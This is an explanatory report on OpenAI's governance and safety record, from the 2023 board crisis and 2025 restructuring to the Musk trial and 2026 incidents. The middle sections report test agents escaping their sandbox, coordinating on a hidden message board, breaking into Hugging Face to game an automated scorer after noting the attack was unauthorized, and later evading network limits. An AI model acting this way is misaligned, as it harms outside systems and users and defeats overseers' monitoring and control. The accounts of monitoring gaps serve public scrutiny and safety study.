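The directors tried once to use their power over the chief executive. In November 2023, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, sat on the board with four others: Sutskever, Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. On November 17, the other four directors dismissed Altman, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board but giving no examples. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned the same day. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did.

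Over the weekend OpenAI's executives pressed the directors to explain themselves or resign, warning that the company would fall apart without Altman. According to a letter that employees later signed, the directors replied that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Sutskever recalled in his deposition that Toner had said something similar. The position is close to the spirit of the stop-and-assist clause. It is coherent for a charity whose purpose is a good outcome for humanity rather than its own survival, but it was a terrible thing to tell people who were deciding whether to stay.

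On Sunday night the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft. By the end of Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed the letter, threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

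Late on Tuesday the two sides reached an agreement. Altman returned as chief executive but gave up his board seat for the time being and accepted an outside investigation of his conduct. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a software executive, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined.

The former directors have given a fairly consistent account of their reasons for removing Altman. Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview that Altman had withheld information for years. She said the board learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman gave directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Sutskever testified that he had written the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. He had considered removing Altman for at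 least a year. But he conceded that much of his evidence came from one colleague, Mira Murati, that he had not checked all of it with the people concerned, and that an inexperienced board had rushed the process.

OpenAI's account of Altman's dismissal rests on an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, which the new board commissioned and summarized in March 2024. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Altman rejoined the board that month. The dispute came up again at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) describes hours of testimony about the dismissal,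 which Musk's lawyers used to attack Altman's honesty. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy told jurors that the documents and every other important witness supported Altman, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026).

The directors' legal power worked as the founders had designed it. No court reversed the dismissal, and investors could not vote to overturn it. But almost all of the company's value lay in employees who could leave together, and Microsoft had a license to OpenAI's technology, plenty of computers and an open job offer for them. The employees also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy some of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion for OpenAI.

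A different OpenAI board might be able to enforce the mission against its staff. The directors who fired Altman never publicly identified a danger that he was ignoring, and the staff who defied them also appealed to the mission. A board that halted a particular model and published its evidence might have found more support.

### The restructuring of October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the business. The business would become a public benefit corporation, while the nonprofit would hire its own staff and run charitable projects in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain compared this plan with the old structure and with the one OpenAI adopted ten months later.

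| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the business | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints the company's directors and approves safety and security decisions |
| Mission comes before profit | Always | No requirement | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | Reportedly about 2% of equity, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion in equity | 26% of equity, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |
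| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No, apart from its safety and appointment powers |

Attorneys General Rob Bonta of California and Kathy Jennings of Delaware were responsible for much of the difference between OpenAI's plan and the outcome. The Delaware Department of Justice credits their "engagement and prompting" for OpenAI's decision in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control. Taylor (2025) agreed in *Built to benefit everyone* that OpenAI made several changes because of its talks with the attorneys general.

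The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the company. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. These figures imply a valuation of about $500 billion. The Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which would value the company at over $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favor speed when the public would benefit from caution. All shareholders now hold ordinary stock with no cap on their returns.

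The Foundation holds a special class of stock that lets it appoint every director of the company and remove any of them. Other shareholders can also remove directors, which OpenAI's page on its structure does not mention. Not For Private Gain found in the company's certificate of incorporation that this takes a two-thirds vote, and that outside shareholders can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share carries one vote, shareholders other than the Foundation would need about 90 percent of the 74 percent of votes they hold together, which they could not reach without Microsoft. They could punish a director for taking the mission too seriously, but the Foundation would choose the replacement.

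On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. On everything else, they may weigh both. Not For Private Gain gives lobbying as an example of a decision where profit and mission could easily conflict but the stricter rule does not apply. Because the stricter rule covers all decisions by the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, it applies to more of the business if the committee takes up more questions.

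The committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can stop a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but is only an observer on the company's. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the company must also sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. A board resolution from September 2024 describes the committee's powers most fully, and Not For Private Gain was still asking OpenAI to publish it after the restructuring.

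The attorneys general also secured continuing oversight. OpenAI must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. Senior managers must be available to meet California officials every quarter, and members of the Foundation's board must be available twice a year. California can hire experts at OpenAI's expense to review a major change, such as a sale of control, and can take disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco. However, OpenAI only has to give notice of such a change, so if the state objected, it would have to persuade a judge.

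### The first year under the agreements

The weakest point of the new structure was that its two boards had almost the same members. In October 2025, all eight Foundation directors except Kolter also joined the company's board. OpenAI argued that this would avoid fragmented governance. It also left seven people supervising themselves. CalMatters asked OpenAI what would keep the Foundation independent, but got no response.

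The agreements gave OpenAI a year to add a second director who sat on the Foundation's board but not the company's. On September 9, 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano. He had led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human intentions from 2017 to 2021, and later founded the Alignment Research Center and advised the US government on testing AI models. He joined the safety committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. In the Foundation's announcement, Christiano called alignment a difficult unsolved problem that made the committee's job "more important and more challenging than ever". He kept his government post but agreed to stay out of the government's work on OpenAI and on model evaluations generally.

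Christiano's appointment plainly met Delaware's condition that at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, not serve on the company's board. California's condition calls for "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" refers to the directors in office when the parties signed, someone already on both boards should have left the company's. That reading may be too literal, and even advocates who have criticized OpenAI harshly do not argue for it. In *OpenAI Report Card*, a review published after the first year, they accept that the appointment met the requirement, but call it the bare minimum and suspect that OpenAI timed it for publicity.

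After two banking executives joined both boards in July 2026, the Foundation had eleven directors. Nine of them also sat on the company's board, an overlap of 82 percent, down from 88 percent. The other two, Kolter and Christiano, can object, ask for information and use their seats on the safety committee, but any majority of the full Foundation board must include at least four of the company's directors.

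Several directors also had business interests. According to the *Report Card*, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the agreement with California, when Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all held shares in Cerebras. Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a software company that partners with OpenAI. These interests do not prove that OpenAI got a bad deal, but they make it harder to rely on a board's judgment that its own members are independent. The California memorandum leaves that judgment to the company's board.

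The memorandum does not require the Foundation to staff its safety committee properly, although the *Report Card* says it does. It requires the company to provide the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably requests for its mission, but it is up to the Foundation's directors to request enough. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo told the jury in May 2026 that the Foundation had hired its first employees only a month before the trial, and that they worked mainly on grants. In the spring, the Economic Security Project and its allies had asked Bonta to check whether the Foundation was really independent and to commission a valuation of its assets before the company sold shares to the public. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock offering in June, according to Fortune (2026).

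### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk's lawsuit went to trial in Oakland on April 27, 2026. Musk argued that the $38 million he had donated created a charitable trust, and that Altman and Brockman breached it by moving the nonprofit's staff and intellectual property into a business that made insiders rich. He also claimed unjust enrichment and accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. He wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, reverse the 2025 restructuring, and award as much as $134 billion to the nonprofit rather than to himself.

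Musk's argument that his donations came with conditions relied on messages from 2015. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reports that Altman asked for $30 million over five years, and Musk replied that governance was "critical" because he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. Weeks later, Altman wrote that he planned a "pure play" nonprofit with a "crystal clear focus" on developing AI safely and distributing it widely. Musk's lawyer, Molo, treated the exchange as an agreement. OpenAI's lawyer, Eddy, answered that no testimony or document showed Musk placing restrictions on his gifts, or anybody promising that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit.

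Molo pressed Brockman on an entry in his journal from OpenAI's early years, which said that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out. The entry, as reported, is about fairness to a co-founder. Musk's side could use it as evidence that Brockman knew such a move was wrong, but it does not show whether he thought a for-profit would betray the public, which is the question that matters for a charity. Brockman testified that his stake had grown to nearly $30 billion, and Sutskever that his was worth about $7 billion, according to Miami Herald's *Elon Musk loses case against Sam Altman over OpenAI's overhaul*. Altman had no direct stake.

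OpenAI's defense was that Musk had supported a for-profit as long as he would run it. Altman and Brockman testified that he demanded control, stopped funding OpenAI when they refused, and tried to fold it into Tesla, his car company. The founders' emails partly support each side. In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that they feared he could end up with absolute control over AGI. Musk replied that they should either start something on their own or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and that he would stop funding them until they committed to staying. He had already spent weeks negotiating over a for-profit, so he did not object to one in principle. But he had also told his co-founders in writing that he would not finance their start-up.

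These emails show that the founders needed money to compete with Google. They also disliked the idea of one person controlling AGI, and objected more when that person was someone else. The fear of concentrated power in their founding story seems to have influenced a decision, since Sutskever and Brockman risked losing their largest donor over it. There is less evidence of anyone in 2017 defending the nonprofit form for its own sake.

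The trial would not decide whether OpenAI was careful enough about safety. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said there might one day be a trial over AI harming humanity, but "that is not this trial". She repeatedly stopped both sides from arguing about AI safety and would not let lawyers answer jurors' questions about it.

On May 18 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue, and he filed in August 2024. OpenAI argued that the deadline had long passed by then, because his direct donations ended in 2017 and the for-profit dated from 2019. Musk replied that the breach became complete, or at least visible to him, only with Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. The judge had twice declined to decide whether the suit was timely because that depended on disputed facts. The jury's finding was advisory, but she accepted it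 at once and dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, along with the claim against Microsoft.

The court therefore decided only that Musk's claims came too late. The jury did not decide whether his donations had created a charitable trust, whether Altman and Brockman had breached one, or whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. It also did not consider OpenAI's argument that Musk's own conduct should disqualify him. OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, called the finding "substantive", and jurors did have to weigh evidence about what Musk knew and when. But a defendant can win on timing whether or not it did anything wrong. Stronger evidence of a betrayal in 2017 or 2019 would also have made it easier to argue that Musk should have noticed sooner.

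Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit (The Decoder, 2026). It is unclear whether he has filed the appeal. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the judge suggested he would struggle, because the timing was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. The verdict does not bind the attorneys general, who were not parties. California law gives its attorney general ten years to sue over charitable assets.

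### Legal force and moral force

OpenAI's founders set it up as a charity in 2015, and that choice still had legal force in 2025, when OpenAI dropped its plan to free the business from the nonprofit's control after the attorneys general intervened. They can't have chosen that legal form to justify a restructuring ten years later. No attorney general had the same power over Anthropic, because its founders never made it a charity.

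OpenAI may have conceded less than it appears, though. Not For Private Gain cites a February 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI was already considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights to defend against a takeover by Musk. When most of the nonprofit's directors also run the company's board, nonprofit control protects the company's leaders from hostile shareholders as well as the mission from profit.

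The profit caps and the nonprofit's authority over AGI were less binding. Contracts required investors and Microsoft to respect them, but the nonprofit's own board could agree to give them up unless a regulator stopped it. The board did so in 2025, and the attorneys general allowed it.

Other parts of the founding story had only moral force. The founders had promised open-source technology "when applicable", which leaves a court little to enforce, and they took investors' money despite their wish to be free from the need for a financial return. Still, the story's moral force evidently troubled Brockman in private. It also gave the directors of 2023 a reason to risk the company's collapse, and let the employees who defeated them describe their own side as the one defending the mission.

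California also used OpenAI's public statements against it in November 2026, when the state sued both the Foundation and the company over the break-in that July. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply even to businesses that were never charities. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by repeatedly claiming to test its models under strict control. If the state wins on that point, OpenAI's safety assurances will have legal consequences as statements to consumers, even if no court decides what the company owes to humanity.

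## OpenAI's step-by-step release of models and its response to the 2026 break-in

The break-in that led to California's suit also tested OpenAI's main idea about how a company learns to make AI safe. OpenAI's leaders have argued for years that the company should release stronger and stronger models and learn from each one. They call this iterative deployment, and Altman traces it to a language model that the company was at first afraid to release.

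### Two versions of the GPT-2 story

In February 2019, OpenAI introduced GPT-2, which could write several coherent paragraphs before drifting into gibberish. OpenAI withheld the full model and its source code for fear of misuse, but gave a few news outlets access to a demonstration. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, recounts that many academic researchers thought the danger was overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI released a partial version and then, months later, the full model.

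*How we think about safety and alignment*, which OpenAI posted in early 2025, places GPT-2 in a period when the company expected AGI to arrive in a single leap. A developer who expects a leap can only practice for it, by treating weak systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI now expects a long series of gradually more useful systems, so it can learn from each one how to make the next one safe. In this view, the post says, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

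In April 2026, Altman traced OpenAI's current approach to GPT-2. He called the fear of releasing the model "a misplaced worry" but credited that fear with leading OpenAI to discover iterative deployment, which he described as "one of the most important things we've figured out".

Miles Brundage, who helped decide how to release GPT-2 and later headed OpenAI's policy research, objected to the 2025 version. He wrote that OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, which was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment. He also wrote that none of that caution depended on expecting a sudden leap. Brundage and Altman agree that the policy began with GPT-2, but Brundage doesn't think the worry was a mistake. If OpenAI's staff remember GPT-2 as a false alarm, they will probably want more evidence before holding back another model than if they remember it as a careful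 release that went well.

GPT-2 came more than three years after OpenAI's founding, so iterative deployment is a later addition to the founding narrative, but it fits easily. The founders had justified building AI themselves by saying that somebody careful should do it, and iterative deployment gave them a reason to think they could also sell it carefully.

### From a harmless release to a general policy

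There is a case for the policy even though GPT-2 did no great harm. The worry may have been reasonable in February 2019, when hardly anyone had used such a model, and the staged release may have helped prevent harm by giving outsiders months to prepare. According to Brundage, many security experts thanked OpenAI at the time for its caution.

One harmless release is also very little evidence of safety. If every release had the same independent chance *p* of causing serious harm, the probability of *n* harmless releases in a row would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest risk consistent with the record at the usual 95 percent confidence level. That risk is 95 percent after one harmless release, about 26 percent after ten, and about 3 percent after a hundred. These figures are too optimistic because they assume a constant risk, while developers build each new model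 to do things the last one couldn't.

OpenAI answers that progress is gradual, so lessons from one model carry over to the next. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that this works best when a company releases models often and changes little each time, but he doubted that OpenAI's releases would always be so similar. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that precautions can stop working between one model and the next. He wrote that if AI improves exponentially, developers who wait for observable effects will inevitably respond too late. OpenAI concedes some of this, writing in 2025 that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

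OpenAI gave some employees access to a 2026 model that could work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models would stop when they ran into the limits of a sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test AI, while the new model often kept trying and sometimes looked for a way out. The earlier models had stayed inside partly because they gave up easily, so OpenAI could infer little from their record about how a more persistent model would behave.

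GPT-2 does support the narrower conclusion that OpenAI's staff overestimated how much people would misuse a text generator. That is a decent reason to check predictions of misuse against actual use. But GPT-2 only produced text, and a person had to use that text before it could hurt anyone, so its release provides almost no evidence about systems that take actions on their own.

Brundage's larger complaint was about the burden of proof. He thought the 2025 post implied that a company should keep shipping unless it has "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers." Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, told Nolan that gradual releases may expose the public to harmful capabilities before the developer has fully dealt with them.

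OpenAI's texts also support caution. In the same post, OpenAI wrote that the best time to act is before risks fully materialize, and it listed options short of full release, such as limiting a model to trusted users. The earlier *Planning for AGI and beyond* said OpenAI would "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment" if the balance of benefits and harms shifted. Altman's 2026 principles call for "erring on the side of caution in the face of uncertainty". However, none of these passages specifies how much harm or uncertainty would warrant holding a model back, so both supporters and opponents of a release could quote them.

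### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Leike, to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The commitment followed from OpenAI's mission, since the company could hardly ensure that AGI benefited humanity if nobody could control it.

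Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. That month, about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told *Fortune* that OpenAI had never provided the promised 20 percent, as Nolan reports. These sources were anonymous, and outsiders cannot inspect OpenAI's computing budget. Three of the four years remained, so OpenAI could in principle have caught up, but it had broken up the team that was supposed to receive the computing power. If the sources are right, this was decoupling, because OpenAI left its public promise in place without providing the computing power it had promised.

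The promise would have required a smaller share of OpenAI's computing power every year. If the total had doubled annually, a fifth of the 2023 amount would have been about 1.25 percent of it after four years. OpenAI apparently failed to keep the promise in the first year, when the required share was largest.

The episode also suggests why learning about safety by releasing models appeals to a company that sells products. Releases bring in revenue as well as lessons, while a research team that needs a fifth of the company's chips competes with the products for them.

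### The break-in of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. It ran tens of thousands of agents, each a copy of a model working alone on a task, and intended to isolate them from one another and from the open internet. Some agents bypassed both restrictions and, over several days, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, and into parts of OpenAI's own research network.

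METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack on Hugging Face with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked. OpenAI had at first described the attack as an attempt to obtain the test's solutions.

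No human told the agents to attack anyone. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes agents that noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorized and then continued with it. Others declined to take part. The attack did not raise the agents' scores, because OpenAI's scorer did not run the check that many of the agents were trying to defeat.

METR described several limits of its investigation. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at July 7 to 13, so it did not assess the earlier incidents in training or the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR wrote that the report noted every removal that was important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledged considering whether a critical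 report might discourage companies from inviting investigators.

OpenAI missed several chances to prevent the attack. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On July 5, a security team responded to an outage that agents had caused, but the people leading the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Testing then resumed, and agents had rebuilt the board by July 8. OpenAI's security staff did not notice unusual activity until July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported an attack. OpenAI later admitted that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

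The tests also lacked protections that OpenAI already used elsewhere. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, and it did not monitor their reasoning during the tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a later experiment, the instructions and controls from ordinary ChatGPT cut the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

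The model most responsible for the break-in was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. Iterative deployment means learning from public use, so it cannot prevent harm from a model that has no public users. It also rather depends on models being safely contained until release. The AI publication Transformer noted at the time that models run "without guardrails inside AI companies".

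OpenAI's handling of the warning signs from May was a different kind of failure. One team had them six weeks before the attack, and they were the sort of evidence that a company committed to learning from its systems should value. OpenAI can fairly say that it failed to follow its own approach, but an approach that depends on noticing each small warning in time gives less protection than it seems to.

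### Is a pause part of the plan?

OpenAI published its post about the long-running model on July 20, the day its investigators connected the activity on its network to Hugging Face. OpenAI had noticed unwanted behavior during limited internal use and paused employees' access. It then built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sessions, and restored access under supervision. OpenAI wrote that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

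In its clearest form, OpenAI's case is that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, so a developer should start with a few users, watch closely, and stop when something goes wrong. Pauses are therefore a normal part of the method. The argument also extends iterative deployment from public releases to use within the company, which partly closes the gap that the break-in revealed. But OpenAI deliberately ran the July tests without any of the new safeguards.

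Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing and explaining what had happened. But he objected in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* that developers have come to expect misbehavior and respond "only insofar as this presents a practical issue with currently proposed deployments". Critics like him argue that step-by-step release postpones caution until something has gone wrong, and works only while the failures are small. One investigator of the break-in, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

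OpenAI's conduct over the following months supports each side on different points.

### From disclosure to the first pause

OpenAI (2026) publicly acknowledged on July 21 that its models had carried out the attack, a day after it linked them to it. It called the incident unprecedented and said it was tightening controls "at the cost of research velocity". Prompt disclosure fits a policy of learning from failure, but OpenAI was slower to give details and did so under pressure. According to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), Brockman avoided journalists' questions at an event on July 23, and the next day OpenAI promised a technical report without saying when it would be released. By July 29 it had announced that METR and Redwood would investigate.

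On August 7 OpenAI also slowed work on Astra, an upcoming model it had been testing that played no part in the break-in. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may be the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

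The Astra decision is the best evidence against the charge that OpenAI waits for harm before acting. OpenAI acted on test results, before release, under a framework it first published in December 2023. The break-in probably still influenced the decision, which came less than three weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had escaped. Its leaders are unlikely to have taken a relaxed view of ambiguous cyber results that month.

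OpenAI disclosed the larger pause on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error, earning rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while the company tested its safeguards on a smaller scale. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figures.

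OpenAI reported that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. This was a meaningful use of computing power, but it didn't fulfill the Superalignment promise, which was to devote a share of all the computing power OpenAI had secured to research into controlling future systems.

In July, more than 1,100 employees of several AI companies, including OpenAI, signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and the company endorsed it within hours. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some people in the industry credited the letter with the pauses that followed.

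Anthropic also paused some training that summer after its own incidents, although its founding story is different. This makes it more likely that the incidents and staff pressure caused OpenAI's pause, and that iterative deployment was mainly a way to describe it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, called the pauses a good first step but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of companies deciding case by case to slow down.

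### The pause in September

OpenAI's new controls failed about a month after it announced them. On September 20, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access during a search test found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI disclosed this on September 25 in a technical report quoted in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). OpenAI said the escape "exposed a gap in our controls over network restrictions" and that it would not resume training its most advanced models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and run further simulated attacks on the system. Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for AI that improves itself, said the company had stopped running its most capable models altogether.

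By OpenAI's account, it stopped running its best models after a fairly minor escape, which fits iterative deployment better than anything else it did that year. There may have been a more serious lapse that weekend. Kahn reports that Transluce, an independent AI research firm, said it had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20. OpenAI did at least stop without a legal order. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that President Trump said around the same time that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

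OpenAI was nevertheless under heavy pressure. In July it had described a few other cases in which its models used accounts they shouldn't have, but by late September it had acknowledged dozens of further incidents. Some affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and in others agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images. Condon notes that the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing its agents' behavior on US federal sites, and that lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down. These pressures probably contributed to the decision.

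OpenAI told reporters that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops, which is candid and consistent with its argument that pauses are routine. It also means that OpenAI expects its precautions to fail again, with stronger models, and is relying on catching the failures early.

### Dismissals and outside scrutiny

Catching failures early depends on employees who report them and outsiders who can check. On October 9 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust" (Associated Press, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI said its investigation found that the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its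 own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company that runs dangerous models needs rules about confidential information, and researchers can break them with good intentions. But the three also wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If they are right, the dismissals work against iterative deployment whether or not each was justified, because employees who worry about losing their jobs are less likely to pass on warnings. The warnings in May had already failed to reach the people who needed them.

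California's suit in November put direct outside pressure on OpenAI. The company's admission in August that it had not extended its usual safeguards to all internal tests may help the state show that its safety assurances were misleading. This complicates a policy of learning in public, because each honest account of a failure can become evidence in court. Courts and regulators that want more disclosure therefore have a reason to reward it.

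On November 16 OpenAI published a post on embedded assessments, which bring outside evaluators inside the company. A year earlier, it had argued in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that independent assessments help to validate a developer's claims and protect against blind spots. METR had then spent six days at OpenAI and found useful information, including a different motive for the attack from the one OpenAI first reported. Learning from failure gives OpenAI a reason to want such help, and so does competition, since Altman had promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

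### The proposal to limit superintelligence

On November 30 Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes their statement that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrenders human control. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient.

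The November proposal departs from the lesson Altman drew from GPT-2. Iterative deployment lets a company proceed and correct its mistakes as it goes, while the proposal would make it prove its safeguards first. The proposal is closer to what Brundage had asked for in 2025, and to OpenAI's decision on Astra. OpenAI also admitted that caution puts a company at a disadvantage if it acts alone. It said that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", and that shared rules would keep careful laboratories from falling behind.

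So far, the proposal has not required OpenAI to give anything up. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to those that didn't.

One proposed measure of progress is perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives it a one-in-five chance has a perplexity of 5, so lower is better. Perplexity takes little computation and allows comparisons between models on the same text. However, it is a poor guide to the danger that OpenAI faced in July. The model behind the break-in was more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and controls around it, but these don't change how well the underlying model predicts a given text. A limit based on perplexity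 would treat the model as equally safe with or without them, so safety would depend almost entirely on which safeguards count as sufficient and who decides.

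## Anthropic's split from OpenAI and its pledge to pause

Anthropic's founders came from the group that built OpenAI's GPT models. In December 2020 OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving after nearly five years. It said that he and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that would probably involve less product development and more research. They started Anthropic in 2021, with Amodei as chief executive and his sister Daniela as president.

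The founders have usually explained the split as a matter of safety and trust. Dario Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that the group had its own idea of how to build AI carefully, and that leaving with people he trusted was more productive than continuing to argue with somebody else's vision. He denied that they had left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or because they objected to selling AI. Futurism gives roughly the explanation he denied, saying that OpenAI took Microsoft's billions and closed off its technology, "prompting the exodus".

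Amodei was there, but he gave this explanation four years later, when Anthropic was taking billions from Amazon and Google. He had an obvious reason to play down any objection to commerce. OpenAI's announcement, made at the time of the split, suggests a difference over products, though OpenAI had its own reasons to keep the parting polite.

The founders' plans for what to do next are less disputed. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a plan to build AI carefully, publish safety techniques that others could adopt, and push competitors to match Anthropic's practices. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". When a recruit joins because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The aim was to make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if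 Anthropic did not exist, a difference nobody can measure directly.

### The founders' part in the race

Critics of this story point out that several founders had done much to start the race they were worried about. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a 2020 paper led by Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, found that a model's prediction error falls predictably as developers add computing power, by about 11 percent for each tenfold increase. Tom Brown was the first author of the paper on GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Amodei was listed last on both papers, as senior researchers usually are. The founders learned from this work that AI would soon become powerful, as did everyone else who read the papers and could afford the computers.

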